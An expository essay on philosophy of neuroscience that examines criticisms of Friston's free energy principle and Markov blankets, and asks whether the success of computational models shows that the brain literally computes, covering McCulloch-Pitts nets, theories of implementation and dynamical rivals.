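The free energy principle is far more general than the fly model, whose predictions experimenters could check one cell at a time. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston, who has developed the principle since the mid-2000s, holds that we can describe anything that keeps itself in existence, from a cell to a person, as if it were minimising free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than its surprise. The principle doesn't predict recordings or choices by itself. Scientists have to use it to build particular models and compare those with data, so the principle has no predictive record of its own. Critics accuse Friston and his followers of mistaking parts of their mathematics for parts of living things, and some of his followers reply that this accusation is a fallacy.

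### Surprise and free energy

The surprise of a sensation is −ln p, where p is how probable the sensation is for that kind of animal. Dry air on the skin is very surprising for a fish but not for a cat. An animal that kept having surprising sensations would soon die, so a living animal must keep its average surprise low.

To calculate p exactly, one has to add up the contributions of every possible cause of the sensation, which is rarely feasible. Variational free energy gets round this with a guess. If s is the sensation, x its hidden cause and q(x) the guessed probability of each cause, the free energy is

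F = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x, s)] = −ln p(s) + Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x | s)]

The last term measures how far the guess is from the correct probabilities given the sensation. It is zero if the guess is right and positive otherwise, so F is never less than the surprise.

Suppose a fish spends 90 per cent of its time in deep water and 10 per cent in the shallows. It feels warm 10 per cent of the time it is in deep water and 90 per cent of the time it is in the shallows. The probability of feeling warm is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which gives a surprise of 1.71. Both places contribute 0.09, so a fish that feels warm is equally likely to be in either.

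| Guessed probability of the shallows | Error of the guess | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.71 | 2.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 1.71 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

A better guess lowers the free energy, but never below the surprise, which is 1.71. To lower the surprise itself, the fish has to swim somewhere cool, where its surprise is 0.20. In active inference, the theory of behaviour that Friston and colleagues built on the principle, improving the guess corresponds to perception and swimming away corresponds to action.

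A biologist could fill in this table from records of where the fish swims and how warm it gets, without showing that anything inside the fish stands for these probabilities.

### Markov blankets

Friston also needed a way to separate an animal from its surroundings, and he borrowed one from statistics. In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the Markov blanket of a variable as a set of other variables that, once known, leave nothing else in the model that helps predict it. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues illustrate this in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) with a burglar alarm and a neighbour, John, who phones when he hears it. John has tinnitus, so he sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. If you know whether the alarm is ringing and how bad John's tinnitus is, learning that a burglar is in the house will not help you predict his call. The alarm and the tinnitus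 are the call's Markov blanket. In general, a blanket consists of a variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

In Friston's version, the blanket consists of sensory and active states that lie between an organism's internal states and the external world. In 2013 he simulated particles that affected one another only at short range. He labelled the eight most strongly coupled particles as internal, and the particles in their Markov blanket formed a layer around them, rather like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find the layer unsurprising, since only nearby particles interacted, and they consider the choice of eight mostly arbitrary.

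If a system has a Markov blanket and meets some further conditions, its expected internal state varies systematically with the expected state of its surroundings. Friston interprets this as the internal state inferring the state of the surroundings.

### Equations without a subject

Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, argues that the free energy principle is a mathematical structure with no empirical content, and that only the models scientists make by interpreting it can be right or wrong. The principle is in this respect like the pair of equations Alfred Lotka published in 1910 for the concentrations of reacting chemicals. Vito Volterra used equations of the same form in 1926 for predators and prey among Adriatic fish. Nobody can say whether such equations are true until someone specifies what the variables stand for. The word "energy" is also left over from an earlier use.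 The physicist Richard Feynman used the underlying method to approximate a physical energy, but the quantity in Friston's principle is purely statistical.

This explains how supporters have used the same principle to argue both that the mind is confined to the brain and that it extends beyond the brain. They interpreted the same mathematics differently. But if no experiment can refute the principle, none can confirm it either. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) says that a mechanical theory explains how a system behaves and a principle explains why. However, a mathematical structure without content cannot explain why any particular fish swims away.

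The forum post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* contrasts the principle with a hypothesis that could be false, namely that the thalamus and cortex process sensory inputs by approximate Bayesian inference, which means revising probabilities in light of evidence. Scientists who test this hypothesis may well calculate a free energy. If the hypothesis succeeds, they will have learned something about those parts of the brain but will not have confirmed the principle.

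### Reading the model into the organism

Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, argues for treating the models in this literature as scientists' instruments rather than as models that organisms themselves use. As Andrews reconstructs it, part of the argument is that scientific models represent things through the social practice of science, which organisms lack. Andrews objects that a "generative model" in this theory is only a joint probability distribution over causes and sensations, so the standards for scientific models don't apply to it. The objection is sound, because analysing the word "model" can't show what is inside a fish. But it doesn't affect van Es's simpler point that a fish's behaviour creates real statistical relations between the fish and the water, which a model can capture without the fish containing that model.

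Bruineberg and colleagues charge, more specifically, that a statistical tool has been mistaken for a physical boundary. They call the tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed boundary a "Friston blanket", and compare the two to contour lines and mountains. One of their examples is a 2018 paper in which Micah Allen and Friston write that a system's existence depends on "conserving its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket". A cell dies if its membrane breaks, but a fact about which variables help to predict others does not hold a cell together.

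They use the knee-jerk reflex to show where this can lead. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, nerve cells in the spine fire and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can make the same cells fire. In a simple model, the hammer and the command are both direct causes of the firing, so the hammer belongs to the command's blanket. If the blanket marked the patient's boundary, the doctor's hammer would be part of that boundary. The modeller can avoid this result by adding the stretched tendon as a step between the hammer and the spine. The tendon then replaces the hammer in the blanket, although nothing about the patient has changed, so the blanket alone cannot settle where the patient ends.

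Some supporters reply that only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy mark real boundaries. But in 2020 Manuel Baltieri and colleagues showed that a Watt governor, the mechanical device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, can also be described as minimising free energy. Anyone who takes that description as proof of inference has to accept that the governor makes inferences too.

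### The literalist fallacy

Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson (2022), in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, think that such critics demand too much of models. They define the literalist fallacy as concluding that models are only instruments because their properties do not literally match those of the target. Realists have never required a perfect match. The van der Waals equation misdescribes carbon dioxide in several ways, but a realist can still believe what it implies about the size and attraction of molecules. Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that a model can similarly combine claims about real things, such as neurons, with abstract devices, such as free energy. A Markov blanket could then represent an organism's boundary indirectly and approximately, without being that boundary.

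They are right that the inference is invalid. But refuting an argument for instrumentalism is not an argument for realism, which needs evidence that some part of the model corresponds to something in the organism. Kirchhoff and colleagues point out that brains and the models both keep their states within limits by avoiding surprise. The Watt governor also keeps an engine's speed within limits, so this similarity is too common to be evidence that brains perform inference.

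A better example in their paper is a 2019 study by Thomas Parr and colleagues, who recorded people's eye movements and magnetic signals from their brains during a task that involved crossing out dots. The coupling between two attention networks changed as people looked around. Parr and colleagues considered this consistent with the idea that the connections encode what a person would see by looking at a given place. The claim is about particular connections, so it could turn out to be false. The evidence for it is still weak because other mechanisms could also change the coupling.

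The accusation also fits Bruineberg and colleagues poorly. They concluded only that a realist reading needs an argument beyond the mathematics and that nobody had given one, not that it must be false. In May 2022, Kirchhoff and colleagues revised their abstract to defend realism about active inference models instead of the principle itself, which brings them closer to Andrews. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) propose a continuum between the two readings instead of a sharp choice. This is reasonable for blankets, which could approximate a cell's membrane well but a patient's boundary poorly.

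### A map of a mapmaker

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston argue in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised 2025) that the charge is itself a fallacy. They describe the principle as a map of only those parts of the territory that themselves act like maps. For example, a biologist's model of a fish describes the fish's own estimate of its surroundings. A biologist who distinguishes the model from that estimate has not confused map with territory.

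This shows that supporters can state the principle without confusion, but not that the fish has an estimate, which is what the critics doubted. Ramstead and colleagues conclude that it has one by defining estimation so broadly that any system coupled to another estimates something about it. In this sense a thermometer makes inferences about the weather, so the claim that brains infer is true but doesn't distinguish brains from thermometers. They also say that nobody needs to assume that a system literally performs inference, because the description is only "as if", a position Van Es could accept.

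Their other argument relies on a mathematical equivalence between the free energy principle and the principle of maximum entropy, under which a modeller chooses the probabilities that fit what is known and assume as little else as possible. They conclude that a model built with the free energy principle is the best possible given what the modeller knows, and that this undermines any strict separation of map and territory.

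A die shows why this does not follow. If all you know about a die is that its average score is 3.5, maximum entropy assigns each face a probability of one sixth. But a die that lands only on 3 and 4, equally often, has the same average. One sixth is the best answer for someone who knows only the average, but it may still be wrong. Ramstead and colleagues accept that a model with inadequate constraints will not be optimal, and that people do sometimes mistake models for reality. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) likewise says only that applying the principle does not necessarily involve this mistake. That is a good defence of the principle, but it doesn't show that any particular application avoids the mistake.

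In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston explains that "as if" means a mathematical equivalence. He argues that astronomers can describe the Moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere, and that at a suitable scale scientists can describe the activity of neurons exactly as inference. In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff replies that such descriptions are exact only under idealised conditions. For example, Galileo's law that a ball rolling into a U-shaped hollow will climb to its starting height holds only without friction. Treating the Moon as a sphere also does not show that it has no craters. And even an exact equivalence would not favour the language of inference over a plain physical description, since both would fit the neurons equally well.

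### What a sound charge must show

A critic who accuses someone of confusing map with territory has to name the feature that person attributed to the target and explain why the model would succeed just as well if the target lacked it. The charge would be sound against someone who attributed the steps of Huxley's hand calculation to the squid axon, since any other accurate method would give the same impulse. It would fail against someone who attributed the sodium current to the axon, because removing the sodium changes what the axon does, as the equations predict. Bruineberg and colleagues meet this standard when they object to inferring a physical boundary from a Markov blanket. They name the feature, and a blanket simplifies a calculation just as well when it includes the doctor's hammer. A critic who complains in general terms that the free energy principle is only a map does not meet the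 standard, because they haven't named a feature.

Researchers can sometimes check directly whether a system has a Markov blanket. Friston has argued that systems whose parts interact only at short range should have one. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) tested one version of this claim on simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete and die. In 96,315 observations of spots, Pearson compared the concentration of a chemical in the core with its concentration in a ring just outside, and took the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge as the blanket. If the flow were a blanket, the core and the ring would share no further information once the flow was known. Instead, accounting for the flow raised the information they shared by about 73 per cent, from 0.075 to 0.130 nats (a unit of information).

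This is because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so once that difference is fixed, a higher concentration inside implies a higher one outside. Using the concentrations at the edge as the blanket reduced the shared information by only about a fifth. Pearson used averages for the core and the ring, so some other division of the full system might still work. A band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as a spot's radius did separate the spot from everything farther away. But the same would be true in any medium where influences travel only short distances, so Pearson does not count it as evidence that the spots infer anything.

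## Does the success of the models show that the brain is a computer?

Critics of the computational framework accept that researchers can predict a great deal by describing brains as computing, but deny that this makes the description literally true. Critics of the free energy principle make the same kind of objection when its supporters attribute Markov blankets and inferences to living things. The computational framework grew out of a mathematical result about highly simplified neurons, and its inventors were already using that result to draw conclusions about real minds.

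### Neurons as logic gates

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the idea that a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, just as a statement is either true or false. Their simplified neurons, or units, work in steps. Suppose a unit fires if at least two of its excitatory contacts and none of its inhibitory contacts were active on the previous step. If inputs A and B make one excitatory contact each, the unit fires only if both A and B were active. If they make two each, it fires if A or B was active. If A makes two excitatory contacts and B makes an inhibitory one, it fires if A was active and B was not.

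They used such units to reproduce an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel hot, but if it stays there longer it feels only cold. Their net needs four units besides the skin's heat and cold receptors:

- The delay unit fires one step after the cold receptor.
- The end unit fires if the delay unit was active on the previous step and the cold receptor was not, which means that the cold has just stopped.
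- The heat unit fires if the heat receptor or the end unit was active on the previous step.
- The cold unit fires if the cold receptor and the delay unit were both active on the previous step.

| Step | Active after a one-step touch | Active after a two-step touch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cold receptor | cold receptor |
| 1 | delay unit | cold receptor, delay unit |
| 2 | end unit | delay unit, cold unit |
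| 3 | heat unit | end unit |
| 4 | none | heat unit |

The brief touch activates only the heat unit, as in the illusion. The longer touch activates the cold unit first, but the heat unit then fires, so the net wrongly predicts a feeling of heat whenever the cold stops. An inhibitory contact from the cold unit to the end unit would correct this. McCulloch and Pitts offered the net as only one possibility, since many other nets could produce the same illusion.

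Their general result was that a net without loops can match any logical condition on a fixed stretch of past inputs, as long as the condition doesn't require a unit to fire when nothing has been active. It depends on five assumptions:

| Assumption | How real neurons differ |
|---|---|
| A neuron fires completely or not at all | Roughly true of nerve impulses, but some cells send graded signals |
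| The same number of active contacts always makes it fire | The number depends on where the contacts are and how recently the cell fired |
| The only delays are at synapses, and all units keep in step | Impulses take time to travel, and no common clock controls the cells |
| One active inhibitory contact always prevents firing | Inhibition often only makes firing less likely |
| Connections never change | They change as an animal learns |

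Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, notes that McCulloch and Pitts admitted that the last two were false. They argued that for every net with changing connections there is a fixed net that gives the same results, perhaps at a different time. But they added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation" of learning, which they took to be a lasting change in the nervous system.

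They were less careful in the paper's conclusions, where they called the activity of a neuron "inherently propositional" and inferred that mental events are about things and that the basic relations in psychology are those of two-valued logic. Piccinini objects that they inferred mental properties from the formal properties of nerve impulses without sufficient grounds. An engineer can describe a fire alarm as ringing if one sensor *or* the other detects smoke, but it doesn't follow that the alarm has a thought containing the word "or". The historian Lily Kay also counts the use of binary logic to understand the brain among the paper's major leaps.

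McCulloch and Pitts also connected their nets with Alan Turing's theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of rules. McCulloch and Pitts stated without proof that a net with a tape could compute everything such a machine can, and that a net without one could compute only some of these things. For example, a net of ten units has only 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible states, so it can't count 2,000 opening brackets to check that the same number of closing brackets follows. *The Computational Theory of Cognition* therefore describes the nets as Turing machines without tapes. People often credit McCulloch and Pitts with proving that neural nets can compute anything a Turing machine can, and Piccinini shows that McCulloch himself spread this mistake.

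Even a correct proof would have applied only to nets that satisfy the five assumptions. To apply it to brains, someone would have to show that brains are such nets, or that the differences don't matter. And if the result is right, each behaviour in a very large class has some net that can produce it, so finding a net that produces one of these behaviours is no evidence that the brain contains that net. McCulloch and Pitts warned that nobody can infer a unique net from behaviour.

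### What makes a system compute?

Anyone who says that brains literally compute needs an account of implementation, the relation between a physical system and the computation it performs. On the simplest account, a system implements a computation if someone can match its physical states to the computation's states so that both go through the same sequence. This condition is far too easy to meet. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun goes through four slightly different states in four seconds. If we label the first and third states A and the second and fourth B, the rock counts as having run the program by this account.

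Hilary Putnam generalised this in 1988, arguing that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Around the same time, John Searle argued that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must have the same structure as the program. Searle concluded that physical processes compute only in the sense that people assign computations to them. If he is right, the brain is a computer only in the sense that the wall is, so calling it one does not report a discovery about the brain.

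David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a physical system implements a computation only if it would also have behaved correctly in other circumstances. If a shop assistant enters 17 and 25, the till shows 42, and if the assistant had entered 17 and 26, it would have shown 43. A till that adds two numbers from 0 to 99 must be able to add all 10,000 pairs correctly. Someone who labels the states of a wall afterwards matches only the sequence that occurred to a computation. Chalmers also required different parts of a complex computation to correspond to different parts of the physical system. These conditions exclude nearly all the computations that Putnam and Searle attributed to rocks and walls.

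Chalmers accepted that every physical system implements some simple computation. On this account, both brains and storms compute. The informative question is therefore which computations a brain performs, and answering it requires evidence about cause and effect in the brain.

Piccinini later developed a narrower account. On this account, a mechanism computes if its function is to process inputs by a rule that depends only on differences between them, and if those differences could exist in many materials. A till qualifies because gears and transistors can both represent its numbers. A storm doesn't qualify because it has no function, and a stomach doesn't because digestion depends on the chemistry of the food. In 2013 Piccinini and Sonya Bahar argued that brains qualify because the effects of nerve impulses depend mainly on their rate and timing. They called neural computation a distinct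 kind, neither digital nor analogue.

This version of the claim could be false. The fly neuron Usnea, for example, needs to process particular neuropeptides to do its part in feeding. A defender can say that the chemical only carries a signal that another chemical could carry, whereas a critic can say that the chemistry is part of what the neuron does. Experiments could show which is right for one cell, but nobody has the answer for whole brains. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, takes the literal view seriously but argues that it remains a matter of perspective without empirical criteria for physical computation. Researchers are still working on this, including Nima Dehghani, who is trying to formalise how computation can arise in physical systems (*What makes computation possible in brains?*, The Transmitter, 2026).

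Being easy to simulate on a computer does not meet any of these criteria. A weather program calculates the next pressure and wind speed at thousands of points from the current ones, but the air moves without calculating anything. As Searle pointed out, a simulated storm makes nobody wet, whereas a simulated cash register produces a real sum. Supporters of the literal claim believe thinking is like addition in this respect, while Searle thought it was like a storm. A successful simulation of a brain's activity would not settle this, because it would be equally successful whichever side was right.

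### How much is success worth?

The argument from success to the framework treats accurate models as evidence that brains compute. It needs a version of the claim that could be false, such as Piccinini's. Evidence then supports that version only to the extent that it would have been less likely if brains did not compute. In terms of odds,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(success if brains compute) / P(success if they don't)

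The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the brain computes, and the models' success was 1.2 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. The odds become 1.2 to 1, which is a probability of 1.2/2.2, or about 55 per cent. With a ratio of 10, the probability would be 10/11, or about 91 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how likely the success would be in either case.

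The ratio is probably close to 1 for much of the evidence. An artificial network with enough units can approximate almost any smooth relation between inputs and outputs. A network trained on recordings from a brain area should therefore predict new recordings of the same kind fairly well, whether or not the area computes. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits was extremely accurate, but few people think that planets compute their orbits.

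A long list of successes need not be strong evidence that the brain is a computer. Ten independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would have a combined ratio of 6.2 and raise the probability that the brain is a computer from 50 to 86 per cent. But if all ten occurred because networks are flexible, they amount to one piece of evidence. The length of the list also depends on how many people build computational models. If 95 per cent of modellers do, most successful models will be computational even if other kinds are just as likely to succeed.

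The best evidence comes from cases where the idea of computation leads scientists to make specific predictions they would otherwise have had little reason to make. The best-known example is the match between dopamine neurons and an error signal from computer science. Halassa's *Is the Brain a Computer?* describes another, from the fruit fly's navigation system.

A fly in a crosswind can face one way while moving another. Its brain receives information about which way its body faces and which way it is moving relative to its body, and has to combine the two to find its direction of travel relative to the world. In a region called the fan-shaped body, four groups of cells each have a wave of activity across a row of columns. The height of each wave depends on how much of the fly's movement is along one of four directions, at 45 and 135 degrees to either side of the way it faces. Another group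 of cells adds the waves, and the peak of the sum gives the direction of travel.

The sum is correct only if the wiring puts the four peaks in the right places. For example, when the fly drifts 20 degrees to the right of its heading, the right-hand wave from the two forward groups has a height of cos 25°, or 0.91, and the left-hand wave has a height of cos 65°, or 0.42. If their peaks lie 45 degrees to either side of the heading, their sum peaks at 20 degrees, which is correct. If the peaks were only 30 degrees to either side, the sum would peak at 12 degrees and the fly would misjudge its course.

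Cheng Lyu, Larry Abbott and Gaby Maimon reported in 2022 that the wiring has the required offsets. Halassa describes this as a prediction that the connectome confirmed. The connectome had been public since 2020, so the dates don't show whether the researchers made the prediction before looking at the wiring. But they had little room to fit the theory to it, because only one arrangement of the peaks gives the right answer. According to Halassa, disrupting the region also impairs navigation while leaving other functions intact.

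Someone who described only how activity spreads through this circuit could record the offsets but would have no reason to expect them. The hypothesis that the circuit adds directions gives a reason, so in this case the likelihood ratio is well above 1. But according to Halassa, the connections of fewer than fifty neurons do the calculation. The offsets are therefore strong evidence that this circuit performs a particular computation, but much weaker evidence that everything a brain does to produce thought and behaviour is computation.

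### Could the framework fail?

If a framework could accommodate any result, good results would give it little support. Imre Lakatos thought that a research programme has a hard core of ideas that its members keep and a surrounding belt of more specific hypotheses that they change when predictions fail. He distinguished progressive repairs to the belt from degenerating ones. Adrien Doerig and colleagues applied this account to neural networks in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2023). The core of that programme is the idea that networks of simple units, computing together, can explain cognition. The belt contains choices about design, training data, tasks and learning rules. If a network classifies a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, that refutes some of these choices but not the core. Doerig and colleagues think the programme is progressive overall because it keeps generating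 new insights and experiments.

The computational framework is broader still, since it also includes models with explicit symbols, rules and learning equations. Most of the disputes it produces, including those over dopamine and memory search, are between computational models. The framework has survived the failure of many models partly because the alternatives were also computational.

The computational framework could still degenerate, if its models mostly explained results after other approaches had predicted them. Chirimuuta's *The Brain Abstracted* describes an earlier dominant framework that failed. Many scientists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries expected to explain the whole brain by reflexes like the knee jerk, in which a sensation leads directly to a movement. Critics complained that this greatly underestimated the brain's complexity, and the computational theory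 replaced it in the middle of the twentieth century. The reflex theory was right about spinal reflexes, but scientists had generalised from them too far.

Lakatos's standard is for deciding which research programmes deserve scientists' time. If the computational framework is progressive, scientists have good reason to keep using it. If it degenerated, they would have reason to leave it, but that would not prove that brains don't compute, since they might compute in ways that modellers had failed to discover.

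### Governors and fingers

A real test of the framework requires a rival that does not describe cognition as computing. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed one, using the Watt governor of a steam engine. An engineer could build a computational governor that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's device has none of these steps. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve a little, which slows the engine down. The angle θ of the arms obeys

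d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where ω is the engine's speed, n the gearing, g gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction. At a steady speed the arms settle where cos θ = g / (l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long, they hang at 57 degrees when the spindle turns at 6 radians per second, and at 66 degrees when it turns at 7.

The arms and the engine affect each other at the same time, so the device doesn't measure first and then calculate. Van Gelder suggested that cognition might work this way too, and that scientists should take a dynamical approach, describing cognition with equations for how quantities change together over time.

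Experiments on finger movements are among its best successes. In the early 1980s the American psychologist Scott Kelso asked people to move both index fingers so that one bent as the other straightened, and then to speed up. At a certain speed the fingers suddenly began bending together. People who started with both fingers bending together did not switch. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with a single equation for φ, the difference in timing between the fingers:

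dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is 0 when the fingers bend together and 180 degrees when they alternate, and b falls relative to a as the movement gets faster. Near 180 degrees, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate 4b − a. With a at 1, this rate is 3 when b is 1 but 0.2 when b is 0.3, so recovery takes 15 times as long. When b falls below 0.25, disturbances grow and the alternating pattern breaks down. Near 0 degrees, disturbances always shrink, at the rate a + 4b, which explains why people do not switch the other way. The model therefore predicted that just before the switch, alternating fingers would recover more slowly from a nudge and their movement would become more variable. Kelso and colleagues confirmed both effects.

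This equation predicts successfully without including inputs, outputs or representations, so successful prediction is not unique to computational models. But the equation doesn't include nerve cells either, and Kaplan and Craver used this model as an example of one that describes a phenomenon without explaining it. It also covers only a simple rhythm, whereas people can plan a holiday or think about someone who died long ago. A critic of the dynamical approach would point out that such thoughts are harder to explain without supposing that something in the brain stands for absent things.

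The two approaches are also less opposed than van Gelder's example suggests. In 1998 the philosopher William Bechtel argued that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the engine's speed, because the valve uses it to respond to that speed. Equations also describe how the voltages in a digital computer change over time. Scientists use both approaches to explain the fly's sense of its heading. They use a dynamical model to explain how the activity keeps its shape, and they describe what the circuit does with that activity as adding directions. If one process can be both dynamical and computational, a dynamical model's success doesn't by itself count against computation.

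### Is computation only a simplification?

Chirimuuta, who also warned of a trade-off between prediction and understanding, regards the comparison with a computer as an analogy that simplifies the brain. Engineers design digital computers so that programmers can ignore most of the hardware. Neuroscientists who treat the brain as if it had the same design can study what it does while ignoring most of its biology. But Chirimuuta argues that structure and function depend closely on each other in living things, and that people who take the analogy literally neglect the difference between an abstract model and the nerve tissue it describes.

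Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, accepts that computational models simplify but denies that this makes them mere analogies. His first example is a pocket calculator. Mathematical addition applies to all numbers, but a calculator with eight digits can't show the sum of 99,999,999 and 1. So "it computes addition" is an idealisation, yet a calculator is a clear case of literal computing. His other example is a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, often changing it greatly. If a programmer writes a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, the compiler may replace the loop with the answer, 5,050, and people still say that the computer runs the program.

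The calculator example is convincing. If a calculator literally computes even though addition idealises what it does, a brain could literally compute even though the models idealise it. The loop example supports a weaker conclusion. The chip gives the result that the program specifies, but it never adds the numbers one at a time, so attributing those additions to the chip would be wrong. In Pylyshyn's terms, the program and the chip are only weakly equivalent. A brain might therefore literally compute the function in a model while using quite different steps.

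Chirimuuta replied that we know calculators compute because people built them to make their causes and effects match the arithmetic closely enough, and asked why anyone should think evolution worked like a computer engineer. Sprevak suggested that survival presents organisms with computational problems, so natural selection could shape brains to solve them without a designer. The philosopher Mohan Matthen added that brains may lack a designer's key for reading their states as numbers, but a correct key may still exist. Given Putnam's rock example, Matthen's side needs a rule for choosing among possible keys. In the fly, the wiring and the effects of disrupting it help supply that rule.

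Chirimuuta also limited the argument to digital computers and allowed that brains might be much more like analogue machines, in which structure and function are less separate. That leaves an empirical question about how much of the structure scientists can change without changing the function. The evidence is mixed. Shiu and colleagues' fly model and the crab's stomach rhythm both keep working despite considerable changes in their parts. But heat exposes the hidden differences between crabs, and Usnea can't perform its function without processing neuropeptides.

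In *The Idealized Mind*, Kirchhoff treats neural computation as an idealisation, so that attributing it to the brain is like calling a real surface frictionless. If computation is an assumption known to be false of brains, then brains don't compute. But the calculator example shows that finding idealisations in a computational model is not enough to establish that the brain doesn't compute. Kirchhoff and colleagues had made a similar point when they described the literalist fallacy. To show that computation itself is the false part, a critic needs an account of implementation that brains fail to satisfy.

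*Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things* offers a general explanation of why idealised models succeed, which Chirimuuta calls haptic realism, after the sense of active touch. On this view, scientists learn about things by handling them, which shapes what they study. They breed standard animals, control laboratory conditions and leave out complications until the remaining relationships are simple enough to use. A model can then work well without describing undisturbed nature. This is a good reason to doubt that laboratory results apply everywhere, but it explains less about the fly's navigation circuit, because the experimenters chose the fly and the conditions but did not shape the offsets in its wiring.

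### Programs, settings and definitions

Romain Brette, a French neuroscientist, argues in a 2026 book that brains are not computers because nobody can program them. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, he traces the opposite impression partly to McCulloch and Pitts, whose nets can perform any logical function only if a modeller is free to choose the connections. The modeller treats the connections as settings, which can be changed before the net runs but not during the run, and the activity as variables, which the net itself changes. Brette objects that a brain has no such division. Synapses change through their own biological processes, so they are variables too, and no user outside the brain adjusts them.

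Brette argues that neither evolution nor the animal itself programs the brain. Evolution does not set individual synapses, because genes specify proteins and constrain development but contain no map of the connections. An animal does not program itself by learning, since a cat cannot rewire itself to play chess. He adds that a heap of transistors could also compute anything if someone wired it appropriately, but that this doesn't make it a computer.

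This is a strong objection to inferring that the brain is a computer from what idealised nets can do when someone chooses their connections, but it is weaker against models of learning. In temporal-difference learning, a fixed rule changes the value of a cue after every error, so the model already treats that value as a variable. Many devices, such as simple pocket calculators, also compute without being programmable. Brette recognises that whether the brain computes is a separate question from whether it is a computer. His claim that a person can't be programmed either is doubtful, because a pupil can follow a teacher's written instructions for long division. But this doesn't show that the pupil's neurons work by following instructions.

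Richards and Lillicrap (2022) argue in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless* that the dispute is about words. They say computer scientists use "computer" to mean physical machinery that could in theory compute any computable function, and that a brain literally is a computer by this definition. Other people use the word for something like a laptop, which carries out stored instructions in order, and a brain is not a computer in that sense. Two people may therefore disagree about whether the brain is a computer while agreeing on all the facts about how it works.

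Richards and Lillicrap are right that many arguments mix the two meanings of "computer". But they define a computer as something that could in theory compute any computable function, and "could in theory" also needs explaining, as Brette's heap of transistors shows. A laptop can compute a new function if its user gives it a suitable program, whereas somebody would have to rebuild the heap. Richards and Lillicrap need to specify which kind of possibility they mean. They also have to assume unlimited memory for laptops and brains alike, because no finite machine has enough memory to compute every computable function. If the claim that the brain is literally a computer follows from a definition like this, it doesn't need support from the models, and a successful model of vision would be no more evidence for it than a successful weather forecast.

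People who agree on what "computer" means can still disagree about whether the chemistry of neurons matters to their function, or whether a dynamical model would predict a behaviour better than a computational one. An abstract on the conference site World Wide recommends moving the debate in this direction. It argues that computational tools matter more in modelling the brain's processes than in modelling the weather, but that this doesn't commit anyone to classifying the brain as a computer.

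### The debate in 2026

The dispute has continued throughout 2026. In August, *Marco Facchin explores the ever-shifting landscape of neuroscience theory and philosophy* (Middlebrooks, 2026) described a workshop, Beyond Neuro-computationalism, where participants discussed other ways to explain cognition. *The brain, in theory* summarises Brette's proposal to see the brain as a developing, self-organising community of living cells instead of an assembly of engineered parts. So far, this proposal suggests a direction for research. To compete with the computational framework on predictive success, it needs specific models that correctly predict something the computational ones get wrong.

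On 2 December, in The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debated whether neuroscientists should use the word "computation" for brain activity. Pessoa's earlier book *The Entangled Brain* (2022) argues that mental functions come from large, overlapping networks rather than separate regions with one job each. Favela's *The Ecological Brain* (2024) combines neuroscience with dynamical models of an animal and its surroundings.

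Pitkow studies how brains might calculate with probabilities. In the interview *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition in our imperfect brains* (Middlebrooks, 2025), he said he hopes to find principles that make things understandable, and suggested that only the principled parts of a brain, not its makeshift ones, can be understood. This is a good reason to look for computations even if they describe a brain only roughly. But it also means computational neuroscientists are likely to find principles where brains have them and overlook the rest, so their successes may give an unrepresentative picture of how brains work.

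Favela raised a different difficulty in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, a discussion with Middlebrooks (2025), when he doubted that even neuroscientists know what they mean by "representation". The word matters because Halassa and many others define neural computation as following a rule while representing something relevant to the organism. In the fly, scientists can identify a wave of activity, the direction it stands for, the cells that use it and the effect of disrupting it. They can't yet identify all the equivalent details for most signals in a human brain, so they can't yet test whether those signals meet the definition.
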